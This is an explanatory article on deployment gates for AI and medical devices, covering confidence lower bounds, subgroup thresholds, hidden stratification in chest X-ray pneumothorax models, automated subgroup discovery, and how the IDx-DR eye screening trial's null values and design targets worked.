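# Deployment gates based on confidence bounds and subgroup performance

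## What a deployment gate is and why an average can mislead it

A deployment gate is a rule, fixed before testing, that decides whether an AI system or a medical device may go into use. The rule names a set of test cases, a measure of performance and the level of performance required, called the threshold. Such gates are common in ordinary software engineering. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, includes a validation tool that compares a candidate model's score with a preset limit and passes or fails the model. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), a study of software that decides what an AI agent may access, set its release standard before the experiments began. Precision, the share of granted permissions that were correct, had to average at least 0.90.

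Both rules compare an observed score with a threshold, which can mislead in two ways. The score comes from a limited number of cases, so a system can pass by luck. An average can also be high even when the system performs badly for some of the people it will serve. Stricter gates use a confidence bound to account for luck, and they apply the threshold to each subgroup to catch uneven performance. A subgroup is a part of the test population defined by a shared feature such as age, skin tone or scanner model.

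### False release and false block

A false release occurs when the gate passes a system whose true performance is below the threshold, and a false block occurs when it stops a system whose true performance meets the threshold. True performance is the rate the system would achieve over an unlimited supply of cases like those in the test. The gate can make these errors because that rate can't be observed.

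Plain names such as "false release" are clearer than the statistical terms "type I error" and "type II error", whose numbering depends on which claim the tester sets out to disprove. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, treat false release as the type I error. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, defines the type I error as failing an agent that meets the threshold.

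For a given amount of test data, a gate that passes fewer inadequate systems also blocks more good ones. Cho and Sun study a smaller decision, when an AI workflow should stop revising an answer and release it. They note that a rule that never releases anything has a perfect safety record but is useless. So a gate also needs power, which is the chance that a good enough system passes.

The threshold should depend on the harm that errors do. In medical testing the two usual measures are sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. A requirement on sensitivity alone achieves almost nothing, because a developer can reach any level of it by flagging more people. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted test evaluation*, therefore ask researchers to set a minimum for both before a study starts.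 In their example, researchers wanted to know whether simple rules based on symptoms could identify which children with sore throats need antibiotics for a streptococcal infection. Of 100 such children, about 35 have the infection, and a rule with 85% sensitivity would lead to about 30 justified prescriptions. The researchers were willing to accept 40 prescriptions in total. That left 10 for the 65 uninfected children, which requires a specificity of about 85%. Few studies set such minimums. Korevaar and colleagues cite a survey of 126 published accuracy studies in which only 12% reported any statistical test related to their aims.

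### From an observed score to a lower bound

Suppose a gate requires 90% sensitivity and a model finds 930 of 1,000 diseased cases. The 93% is the point estimate, the performance observed on the test set. Another 1,000 cases from the same source would give a slightly different figure. If the gate only compared the point estimate with 90%, a model whose true sensitivity was just below 90% would pass about half the time. With only 100 diseased cases, a model with a true sensitivity of 85% would pass about one time in ten.

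A confidence interval puts a range around the point estimate. The method that produces the range has a coverage, which is how often, over repeated samples, the interval contains the true value. The low end is the lower confidence bound, and a gate built on it releases the system only if the bound reaches the threshold. One widely used method is the Wilson interval, for which Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, give the formula. With p̂ for the observed proportion, n for the number of cases and z for a constant that depends on the confidence level, the lower end is

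lower bound = ( p̂ + z²/(2n) − z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For a score of 930 out of 1,000 and the usual 95% interval, z is 1.96 and the bound is about 91.2%. That is above 90%, so the model passes the gate. The lowest passing score would have been 919.

The 95% describes how often the method succeeds over many tests. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular interval contains this model's true performance. People with advanced statistical training make that mistake too, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a November 2026 review of 55 studies. The correct reading is useful for a gate because it means that if developers submit many systems that fall short of the threshold, the bound limits the share that pass.

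How tight the limit is depends on whether it comes from a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval, which reports often leave out. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% of repeated tests on each side, so its low end is also a one-sided 97.5% bound (Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly, 2021, *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*). A one-sided 95% bound puts the whole 5% on the low side, so it is higher than the low end of the two-sided interval, at about 91.6% for 930 of 1,000. A model that found 916, 917 or 918 cases would pass on the one-sided 95% bound and fail on the two-sided interval. In draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes two-sided 95% intervals as typical and calls conclusions drawn from point estimates "not generally acceptable" in a primary analysis. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in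 business use, uses the one-sided 95% bound.

A developer who tests repeatedly and reports the first success is more likely to pass a gate by chance. A system whose true performance is exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing a one-sided 95% gate on a single attempt, and about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

### Wilson bounds, exact bounds and the smallest test that can pass

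The Wilson formula uses an approximation, so its coverage sometimes drops below the stated level. The Clopper–Pearson or "exact" method uses the binomial distribution itself. Its lower bound is the value of the true sensitivity at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur with probability α, the tolerated rate of false release. Of the methods that Garthwaite and colleagues compare, only Clopper–Pearson guarantees the stated coverage for every true sensitivity.

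Because of this guarantee, the exact bound is usually lower than it needs to be. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" for anyone who doesn't insist on the guarantee, and they recommend Wilson or a closely related method for samples of 40 or fewer. With 1,000 cases, the choice between the methods hardly matters. The exact bound for 930 is also about 91.2%, and both methods set the passing score at 919.

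In small samples the methods can part ways, and a test without a single error shows this most simply. A system with true sensitivity s finds all of n diseased cases with probability sⁿ. If the gate is to pass an error-free result, a system sitting exactly at the threshold must have no more than an α chance of producing one:

thresholdⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(threshold), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

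n ≥ ln(α) / ln(threshold)

At a one-sided 5% significance level, a threshold of 90% needs at least 29 cases without a miss, and a threshold of 95% needs 59. At a one-sided 2.5% level, they need 36 and 72. With fewer cases, no system can pass an exact gate, however good it is. If there is one miss, the 90% threshold at the 5% level needs 46 cases instead of 29.

With a one-sided 5% Wilson bound, a gate with a 90% threshold would pass a system that finds 25 out of 25 cases. But a system with a true sensitivity of 90% does this about 7% of the time, which exceeds the gate's 5% limit on false releases. The exact bound keeps the gate within that limit by requiring four more cases, or 29 out of 29. Since the gate exists to cap false releases, the extra cases seem worth testing, and the exact bound is the safer choice wherever subgroups are small. The Wald interval, which most textbooks teach, is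 much worse than either. It has no width after an error-free test, so one success in one trial would give a lower bound of 100%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) advises against the Wald interval for general use.

British approvals of COVID-19 tests show how little a small error-free sample can establish. The country's medicines regulator required data from at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases for emergency authorisation, and its profile of a desirable test had 97% sensitivity and 99% specificity. With no errors in 30 negative cases, the one-sided 95% lower bound on specificity is only about 90%. Sammut-Powell, Reynard and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the effect of evaluation sample size on the sensitivity and specificity*, estimated how often a test that had just met the desirable profile would fall short in use, which they defined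 as a sensitivity below 93% or a specificity below 97%. The probability of falling short on specificity was 39% after 30 negative cases and about 2% after 250. A confidence interval cannot give such probabilities about the true value, so the researchers had to assume that every level of specificity was equally likely beforehand. That assumption is pessimistic for tests that had already done well in the laboratory, so the 39% may be too high, but the fall from 39% to 2% is a more reliable finding.

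Wilson and exact bounds both assume that the cases are independent. Scans of the same patient tend to succeed or fail together, and the FDA draft warns that ignoring this can make the intervals too narrow. One remedy is to resample whole patients rather than individual scans.

### What power costs

A gate that passes a model only if it misses none of 29 cases holds false releases under 5%, but it also blocks many good models. A model with a true sensitivity of 95%, well above the 90% threshold, gets through 29 cases without a miss only 23% of the time, so the gate wrongly blocks it the other 77%. The gate with 1,000 cases does far better, passing a model with a true sensitivity of 93% about 92% of the time, although it still passes a model at 91% only about one time in six.

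Power depends mostly on the distance between true performance and the threshold. Korevaar and colleagues calculate that a study needs 179 infected children to have 90% power to show a sensitivity of at least 85% when the true figure is 92%. The required sample grows sharply as true performance gets closer to the threshold. *Minimally acceptable criteria and required sample size for an accuracy study* (2026) concerns a prenatal blood test for sickle cell disease with a required sensitivity of 99%. If the true sensitivity were 99.5%, the study would need 2,582 affected fetuses and would have to enrol 65,509 pregnancies to find them. If the true sensitivity were 100%, it would need 268 affected fetuses by the Wilson formula, or 299 by the more conservative exact formula.

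A blocked system is therefore not always a bad one, and some gates have a separate result for insufficient evidence. *AgentAssay* passes an agent if the Wilson lower bound reaches the threshold, fails it if the upper bound is below the threshold, and otherwise returns "inconclusive". Against a threshold of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of its trials is inconclusive after 50 trials and after 100, and passes after 200. The sore-throat study was similarly inconclusive about one of its rules. The rule's point estimates for sensitivity and specificity were both above 85%, but the confidence intervals extended below 85%, and the researchers declined to endorse it.

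### A failing subgroup inside a passing average

The model that found 930 of 1,000 cases comfortably passed its gate. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 cases came from a common type of scanner and the other 100 from a rarer one.

| Cases | Found | Sensitivity | Wilson lower bound | Exact lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 930 | 93% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| 900, common scanner | 855 | 95% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
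| 100, rarer scanner | 75 | 75% | 65.7% | 65.3% |

On the rarer scanner the model misses one diseased patient in four. The Wilson interval for its sensitivity there runs from about 66% to 82%, well below 90%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the shortfall. The average hides this because it is a weighted mean, 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93%, and its lower bound of 91.2% does not limit how low sensitivity can be on either scanner. If the model had found all 900 cases from the common scanner, it could have found as few as 19 of the other 100 and still passed.

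Collecting more data in the same proportions would make the problem worse. With 100,000 cases, the lower bound would rise to about 92.8%, so the model would pass the gate by a wider margin while still missing a quarter of the patients on the rarer scanner.

The average correctly predicts how many diseased patients the model will find in total if the hospitals using it have the same mix of scanners as the test set. Another hospital may have a different mix. If more than a quarter of its diseased patients are scanned on the rarer scanner, overall sensitivity drops below 90%, even though the model hasn't changed. The average also overstates sensitivity for patients on that scanner, which is 75% whatever the mix.

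Developers could find this failure because someone had recorded which scanner took each image. When data lack such a label, the same split can exist, but nobody can test for it directly.

### Two separate demands

A gate can require that results allow for sampling error or that the model pass in every subgroup, and it can impose either requirement without the other. The gate in the example imposed only the first. It allowed for sampling error properly but passed a model that fails on one scanner. TensorFlow's validation tool can impose the second. It compares the observed value for each subgroup, which engineers call a slice, with the limit and reports failures by slice. Its configuration has a field named "lower_bound", but the field holds the threshold, not a confidence bound.

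With a smaller test, a slice-by-slice check can pass a model that falls short on every subgroup. Suppose that a model finds 76 of 80 cases from the common scanner and 19 of 20 from the rarer one. It scores 95% on each subgroup, so it passes a 90% threshold. But the Wilson lower bound is 87.8% for the common scanner, 76.4% for the rarer one, and 88.8% for all 100 cases together, so the data are compatible with a true detection rate below 90% on both scanners.

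A gate that combines both requirements passes a model only if the lower bound in each subgroup reaches the threshold. It would have blocked the original model because of the 75 in 100, but it would also block many good models. With 100 cases from the rarer scanner and a two-sided 95% interval, a model has to find at least 96 to pass. If its true sensitivity on that scanner were 95%, the same as on the common one, it would reach 96 only about 44% of the time. Each additional subgroup adds another chance of blocking a good model.

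### Missing cases and missing answers

When data are scarce, a poor system is more likely to pass a gate based on the point estimate. On the rarer scanner, where true sensitivity is 75%, a model tested on only 10 diseased cases passes if it finds 9 or 10 of them, which happens about 24% of the time. With 100 cases, the chance of passing is below one in a thousand, so a developer has no incentive to collect more data. A gate based on the lower bound gives the developer a reason to collect more, because no model can pass with only 10 cases, even if it finds all of them.

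This protection covers cases that are missing at random or were never collected, but not hard cases that drop out because they are hard. Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025), in *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, observe that most diagnostic studies exclude patients with missing or inconclusive results, and that this can inflate both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a quality filter rejects 20 of the 100 images from the rarer scanner, leaving those patients without an answer, and the model would have missed the disease in all 20. Sensitivity on that scanner rises from 75% to 75 out of 80, or 94%, and a point-estimate gate now passes it. The bound for that subgroup, at 86.2%, still blocks release, but the bound for the whole test set rises from 91.2% to 93.3%.

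The remedy is to decide before the test how to count such cases. Fierenz and colleagues describe a "setback strategy", which counts each one as an error, and the FDA draft recommends a worst-case analysis on the same principle. When these cases count as errors, the result for the rarer scanner is again 75 out of 100.

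## Chest X-rays with drains: failures inside unlabelled subgroups

Medical image collections often do not record the subgroups that a gate would need to check. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan, and a model may detect some of them much better than others. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) use the term hidden stratification for data that contain unlabelled subgroups on which performance differs. They were most worried by an example involving collapsed lungs.

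### A model that detects the treatment

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air fills the space between the lung and the chest wall and impairs breathing. Some forms lead to respiratory failure and circulatory collapse if untreated, according to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*, a review of AI tools. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Another X-ray taken while some air remains shows both the pneumothorax and the drain. A collection of X-rays built from hospital records therefore includes many patients whose pneumothorax doctors had already found.

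Training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label. A drain is easy to see, while a small pneumothorax can be so faint that radiologists miss it. A model can therefore score well by detecting drains.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that copied the well-known CheXNet design. It was trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist looked through the model's errors, noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled the test images for drains. Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

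The main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with a pneumothorax higher than a randomly chosen X-ray without one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
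| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

A gate that required an AUC of 0.85 would have passed this model on its overall score, even though it performed worst on patients without a drain. Those patients most needed the model, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill and patients with a drain are already being treated. Of the patients the model flagged, 90% of those with a drain had a pneumothorax, compared with 60% of those without one. Part of this difference would arise even if the model were equally accurate in both groups, because pneumothorax is rarer in patients without a drain and so a larger share of their alarms are false.

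The difference in AUC alone does not prove that the model relied on drains. Undrained cases may be smaller and harder to see, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that this could exaggerate the gap. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, compared cases of similar size, using 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital. Tubes still made a pneumothorax easier for the models to detect. The models also performed worse when the X-rays without a pneumothorax contained tubes, which pneumothorax size can't explain.

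The Munich figures also show how well a model could score by detecting tubes alone. Among patients with a pneumothorax on one side, 507 of 677 had a tube, compared with 293 of the 2,302 patients without a pneumothorax. A rule that flagged only the patients with a tube would have had a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 87% and an AUC of 0.81. The established models, trained on public data, reached no more than 0.78. The rule would have done worse than guessing on the 170 patients who had a pneumothorax but no tube, because it would have missed all of them.

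Better training data reduced the problem. One of the Munich team's own models, trained on public images with outlines of the collapsed lung for about half of the positive cases, had an AUC of 0.77 on images with tubes and 0.60 on images without. A later version, trained with outlines for every positive case, scored 0.89 and 0.83. Its training images also came from more hospitals, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement.

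Newer models still show the pattern. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested large models that had learned general features from medical images. When the researchers trained only a simple classifier on those features, none of the models did better than random guessing on small pneumothoraces without a chest tube. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examined a model trained on X-rays and text. Among X-rays without a pneumothorax, the model assigned higher confidence to a pneumothorax when the image showed a drain.

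### Photographs, hips and limbs

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also looked for hidden stratification in CIFAR-100, a standard dataset that already had subgroup labels. It contains 60,000 small images in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses of equal size. The researchers trained a network on the broad classes alone and measured its accuracy on each subclass. Accuracy on the weakest subclass could be more than 30 percentage points lower than on its class as a whole. Shuffling the subclass labels within each class reduced the variance between subclasses by 66% on average, so chance could not account for most of the variation.

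They then damaged the training data on purpose. Removing three-quarters of the dolphin images cut accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. Giving a quarter of the mountain images random labels cut accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%, while accuracy on the broader class fell from 87% to 82%.

The medical results were similar. A hip fracture model from Adelaide had an AUC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 98.1% on 643 fractures. Its sensitivity was lower on the 38 subtle fractures (90.0%) and on the 81 cervical fractures (91.1%), which affect the neck of the thigh bone. Both shortfalls in sensitivity were statistically significant, although the differences in AUC were not. The size of the shortfalls is uncertain, because with only 38 subtle fractures, the lower confidence bound on a sensitivity of 90% is below 80%.

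MURA is a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal. A model trained on 13,942 cases and tested on 714 had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The researchers doubt that this gap matters much to patients, since degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding. They report relative differences of over 20% on clinically important subgroups, and in the chest X-ray case, 0.94 is about 22% higher than 0.77.

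They attribute such failures to four causes:

- **Low prevalence.** The training data contain few examples, as with cervical hip fractures.
- **Poor labels.** Radiologists had marked only 60% of the degenerative joint disease in MURA as abnormal.
- **Subtle features.** A hairline fracture differs less from a healthy bone than a displaced one does.
- **Spurious correlates.** A feature such as a drain accompanies the disease without being part of it, and the model fails on cases that lack it.

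The evidence for the first two causes is the most direct, because the CIFAR-100 experiments changed each one and measured the effect. In the medical data the causes overlap, and rarity alone is a poor predictor of how well a model detects a subgroup. Metal implants were rarer in MURA than fractures or degenerative disease, yet they were the easiest to detect.

### Three ways of finding a hidden subgroup

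The first method is schema completion. Before the test, experts list the subgroups that could matter. They then label every test case by subgroup and measure performance in each one. The researchers obtained the hip and MURA results this way. A professional body could draw up one list for every developer to use, but the method misses any subgroup the experts don't think of, and a new treatment can make the list out of date. Lists can also become unmanageable. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon's *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification* mentions a skin-lesion dataset with more than 2,000 diagnostic categories that still left out some important visual differences.

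In error auditing, a person compares the cases the model got right with those it got wrong, looks for a feature that is more common among the errors, labels that feature across the test set and measures the difference in performance. The chest drain result came from such an audit. The auditor doesn't need a list of subgroups in advance but has to spot the pattern by eye. A rare, dangerous disease may produce too few errors for anyone to notice.

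In algorithmic measurement, software searches for the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means clustering to sort images into two, three, four or five groups, based on how similar the numbers were that a network computes for each image just before its final score. For each number of groups, they picked the two groups with the largest difference in error rate among those with more than 100 images. From these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart.

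Clustering worked well for pneumothorax. Drains appeared in 17% of cases in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. Clustering failed in MURA, where degenerative disease made up 12% of one group and 8% of the other, although it accounted for 43% of abnormal cases overall. Clustering can find a subgroup only if the network's features separate it from the rest, and a person still has to work out what the images in a group have in common.

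### A pneumothorax model that passed

An Australian study tested whether a model with more detailed training would avoid the drain problem. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) evaluated a commercial product trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays, including drains. Three specialist radiologists labelled the 2,557 X-ray studies used for testing. The researchers examined four subgroups each for simple pneumothorax and for tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe to one side. The subgroups were patients without a drain, without fractures, without air under the skin, and not upright during the X-ray.

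The researchers counted a fall in AUC of more than 0.05 as clinically significant. For each subgroup, they subtracted the overall AUC from the subgroup's AUC and computed a confidence interval for the difference, widened to allow for eight comparisons. A subgroup passed only if the lower end of its interval was above −0.05. This is a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any shortfall is smaller than a stated margin.

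All eight comparisons passed. For simple pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 without a drain. The largest drop was in patients who were not upright, whose AUC was 0.968, with an interval for the difference of −0.030 to 0.001. The CXR-14 model would have failed the same test because its AUC without drains was 0.10 below its overall AUC.

A margin of 0.05 is generous for such an accurate model. At an AUC of 0.981, the model puts 1.9% of pairs of positive and negative cases in the wrong order. A drop to 0.931 would more than triple that to 6.9%. The measured differences were much smaller than the margin, so the conclusion about drains doesn't depend on the margin being generous. However, the comparison was also lenient because each subgroup was part of the overall set it was compared with.

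The study shows that a pneumothorax model need not fail on patients without drains. It provides much less evidence about subgroups that nobody has named. The researchers chose all four subgroups in advance, and the training labels covered three of them. The fourth, patients who were not upright, had the largest fall in AUC, which Seah and colleagues treat as circumstantial evidence that detailed labels help. The test data came from the same population as the training data, and only 65 simple and 39 tension cases lacked a drain. The product's maker, Annalise.ai, funded the study and employed most of its authors, though Oakden-Rayner, who had described the original problem, was an independent co-author.

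### When the best average model is a poor choice

Developers also use averages to choose between models. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the models that do best in one setting also do best in another. They trained 1,800 models to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays, using images from four sources, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Models that were more accurate on the original sources were also more accurate across all the new images, with a correlation of 0.86.

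The researchers then recorded which models classified which new images correctly, and searched for large subsets in which the relationship was reversed. In one subset of 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60. This subset had a higher share of patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs than the full set, and a different share with support devices, a category that includes tubes. Across the datasets, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation ranged from 6% of the new data for sketches of objects to 75% for chest X-rays.

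Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The experiments support the weaker claim that models that were better on average tended to do worse on the subset. This negative correlation across many models does not show that the top model came last on the subset or that its accuracy there was unacceptable.

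The search was also designed to find such reversals, so finding some is not surprising. But the reversal persisted when the researchers checked each subset on models that had not been used in the search. Subsets chosen at random kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images showed almost none, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The pattern did not extend to general vision-language models used without further training, whose accuracies on the original and selected images rose together. The lesson for developers is to compare candidate models on subgroups before choosing one to submit to the gate.

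### Tests of automated subgroup discovery

The MIT method needs hundreds or thousands of models. Another approach takes less computation because it examines one model at a time, much like the 2020 clustering. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) combined each image's features, extracted by a separate, general-purpose image model, with the prediction of the medical model under test. Software then used this information to sort the images into 15 groups, without access to the correct diagnoses or any patient data.

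To test whether the groups were meaningful, the researchers planted two artefacts in chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made both more common in diseased cases. The software recovered groups on which the model's accuracy matched its accuracy on the planted subgroups. The researchers knew the right answer, so this result is encouraging, but planted marks are probably easier to find than subtle differences in disease. On real skin images, the method found a group of 738 lesions on which the model's accuracy was 5%.

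*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, October 2026) described a larger test, which used 223,228 chest X-rays and a model that detects an enlarged heart. The model's sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across subgroups based on recorded features such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and from 10% to 98% across the 15 discovered groups.

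That comparison makes the software look better than it is. The software groups images partly by the model's own predictions, and any group in which the model flags nearly everything will have high sensitivity and low specificity. The group with the lowest accuracy, 61%, was one of these, with 98% sensitivity and 2% specificity. The wide range is therefore partly a result of how the software formed the groups, and only partly evidence that it found distinct kinds of patient.

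Some groups were recognisable, such as one containing many patients with pacemakers, but others matched no recorded feature. The researchers retrained the model to do better on the pacemaker group. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemaker labels, but only 200 test images had such labels, so the gain may be due to chance. The groups changed when the researchers switched to an image model trained on medical data. Four of the 15 were then associated with lung diseases, compared with none before. A developer could therefore get different subgroups, and perhaps a different gate result, by changing the image model.

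Researchers have not agreed on how to judge methods that search for unlabelled subgroups. *HiBug2* (2025), which presents another search tool, notes that there is no correct set of groups to compare the results against. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) objects that the discovered groups may make no clinical sense.

A search through many possible groups will also turn up some that look bad by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) studied this problem using a language model's errors. Its procedure selects suspicious patterns in one half of the data and reports only those that recur in the other half. In simulations with no real patterns, modelled on a benchmark sample of 115 questions, the first step selected at least one false pattern 23% of the time, and the second step cut this to 8.5%. But with samples of 115 to 160 questions, the procedure confirmed a real difference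 of 10 percentage points in less than 4% of simulations. Finding nothing in a small test set is therefore weak evidence that no subgroup is failing.

### What a gate can do about unnamed subgroups

A gate can't set a threshold for a subgroup that nobody has defined, but it can require developers to look for subgroups before the final test. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon propose that professional bodies list a few "subsets of concern" for each medical task, which are subgroups where a model is likely to do badly and errors would be dangerous. Developers of a pneumothorax model would have to report its performance on patients without drains. If the test set had too few cases from a listed subgroup, developers would collect more. A model needs at least 29 undrained cases to pass an exact gate with a 90% sensitivity threshold. Only one pneumothorax case in five lacked a drain in CXR-14, so at that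 rate a developer would have to collect about 145 pneumothorax cases at random, or far fewer by selecting undrained cases directly.

Audits and clustering can add groups to the list if they use different data from the final test. If developers choose a group because the model did badly on it, the same cases will tend to exaggerate the problem. If they then retrain the model to improve its performance on that group, those cases no longer provide a fair test. The gate should therefore fix each group's definition before computing the lower confidence bound on fresh cases.

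A gate could apply its threshold even to a group that no doctor can explain, because Bissoto and colleagues formed their groups on one set of images and used the same rule to assign new images to them. The main obstacle is group size. The smallest of the 15 groups had 223 test images, and in some groups as few as 8% of patients had an enlarged heart. At that rate, 223 images would include about 18 diseased cases, too few for any model to pass a 90% threshold on sensitivity. When a group fails or has too few cases, the gate could still allow a restricted release in which specialists read those patients' X-rays without relying on the model, as Bissoto and colleagues suggest for groups with high error rates.

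No search can find a subgroup that is missing from the data. To catch such subgroups, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon recommend that experts keep auditing the model's errors after release and add any new subgroup they find to the tests that later models must pass.

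## The IDx-DR eye screening trial: which number has to clear the threshold

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could give a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is a leading cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Before enrolling any patients, its developers set the criteria it had to meet, with input from the FDA. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial.

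Ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took four hours of training and then ran the system. Certified photographers took a second, more detailed set of images, and three readers at an independent centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the AI's output. The system had to detect retinopathy that was more than mild, or swelling of the central retina, in at least one eye. IDx, which developed the system, paid for the trial, and two of the five authors held shares in the company. To limit IDx's influence, a contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the data were final.

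IDx-DR and the reading centre both produced a result for 819 people, of whom 198 had the condition.

| | Correct results | Observed | Reported estimate (95% interval) | Stated figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.4% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) | 85% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 89.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) | 82.5% |

The lower bound for specificity is well above 82.5%. The lower bound for sensitivity is 81.8%, so IDx-DR failed if the threshold was 85% and the lower bound had to reach it.

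### The value the bound had to exclude

Abràmoff and colleagues call 85% and 82.5% "superiority endpoints" and report that the system exceeded them. The FDA's decision summary, republished as *IDx-DR* in Innolitics' online database of device filings, calls the same figures "performance thresholds". Anyone who read only the summary would conclude that the system had to show a sensitivity above 85%.

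The trial instead tested performance against null values, the levels that the data had to rule out, which Abràmoff and colleagues give in their statistics section as 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The tests were one-sided at the 2.5% level, and the trial succeeded only if it rejected both null values. This is equivalent to a deployment gate that requires the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval to be above the null value for each measure. The lower bounds were 81.8% for sensitivity and 88.3% for specificity, both well above their null values.

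The 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses. These are design targets: the performance that the planners assumed when they worked out how many people to enrol. The usual formula for the number of cases is

n = ( z_α·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β·√(p₁(1 − p₁)) )² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the null value, p₁ is the design target, z_α is 1.96 for a one-sided 2.5% test, and z_β depends on the power. With 75%, 85% and a power of 85%, the formula gives 149 diseased participants, which is exactly the number in the trial's plan. With 77.5%, 82.5% and a power of 90%, it gives 682 participants without the disease, again the planned number. The match confirms how the planners used the two pairs of figures. They could not have used 85% as both null value and target, because the denominator would then be zero and no sample would be large enough.

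The choice of null value strongly affects which systems pass. With 198 diseased participants, a system needed to find 161 of them, or 81.3%, for its exact lower bound to clear 75%. IDx-DR could therefore have passed with an observed sensitivity below the 85% the FDA called a threshold. For its lower bound to clear 85%, it would have needed to find 179, six more than it did.

The trial's observed sensitivity of 87.4% is a point estimate that exceeds the 85% design target. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would find at least 173 of 198 cases about one time in five. The trial is good evidence that the true sensitivity is above 75%, but weak evidence that it is above 85%.

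A null value of 75% may still have been reasonable. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard. In its summary, the FDA also reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so repeat screening would give further chances to catch a missed case, and that the system would bring screening to people who now go without. Both points support accepting 75%, though that figure does not appear in the summary.

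### What a bound above 85% would have cost

For a Wilson lower bound to reach a threshold p₀, the number of cases has to be at least

n = z²·p₀(1 − p₀) / (p̂ − p₀)²

At the observed sensitivity of 87.4%, a threshold of 85% requires about 870 diseased participants, more than four times as many as the trial had. The exact bound requires slightly more. Because the gap between 87.4% and 85% is so small, a slight change in the estimate changes the required number a lot. At the reported estimate of 87.2%, it rises to about 1,010.

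If the system's true sensitivity were 87.4%, about half of all trials with even 870 diseased participants would observe a lower sensitivity and fail. To have the 85% power that the planners wanted, the trial would have needed about 1,930 diseased participants. The actual trial enrolled 900 people to get 198 with the disease, so at the same rate it would have needed to enrol nearly 8,800.

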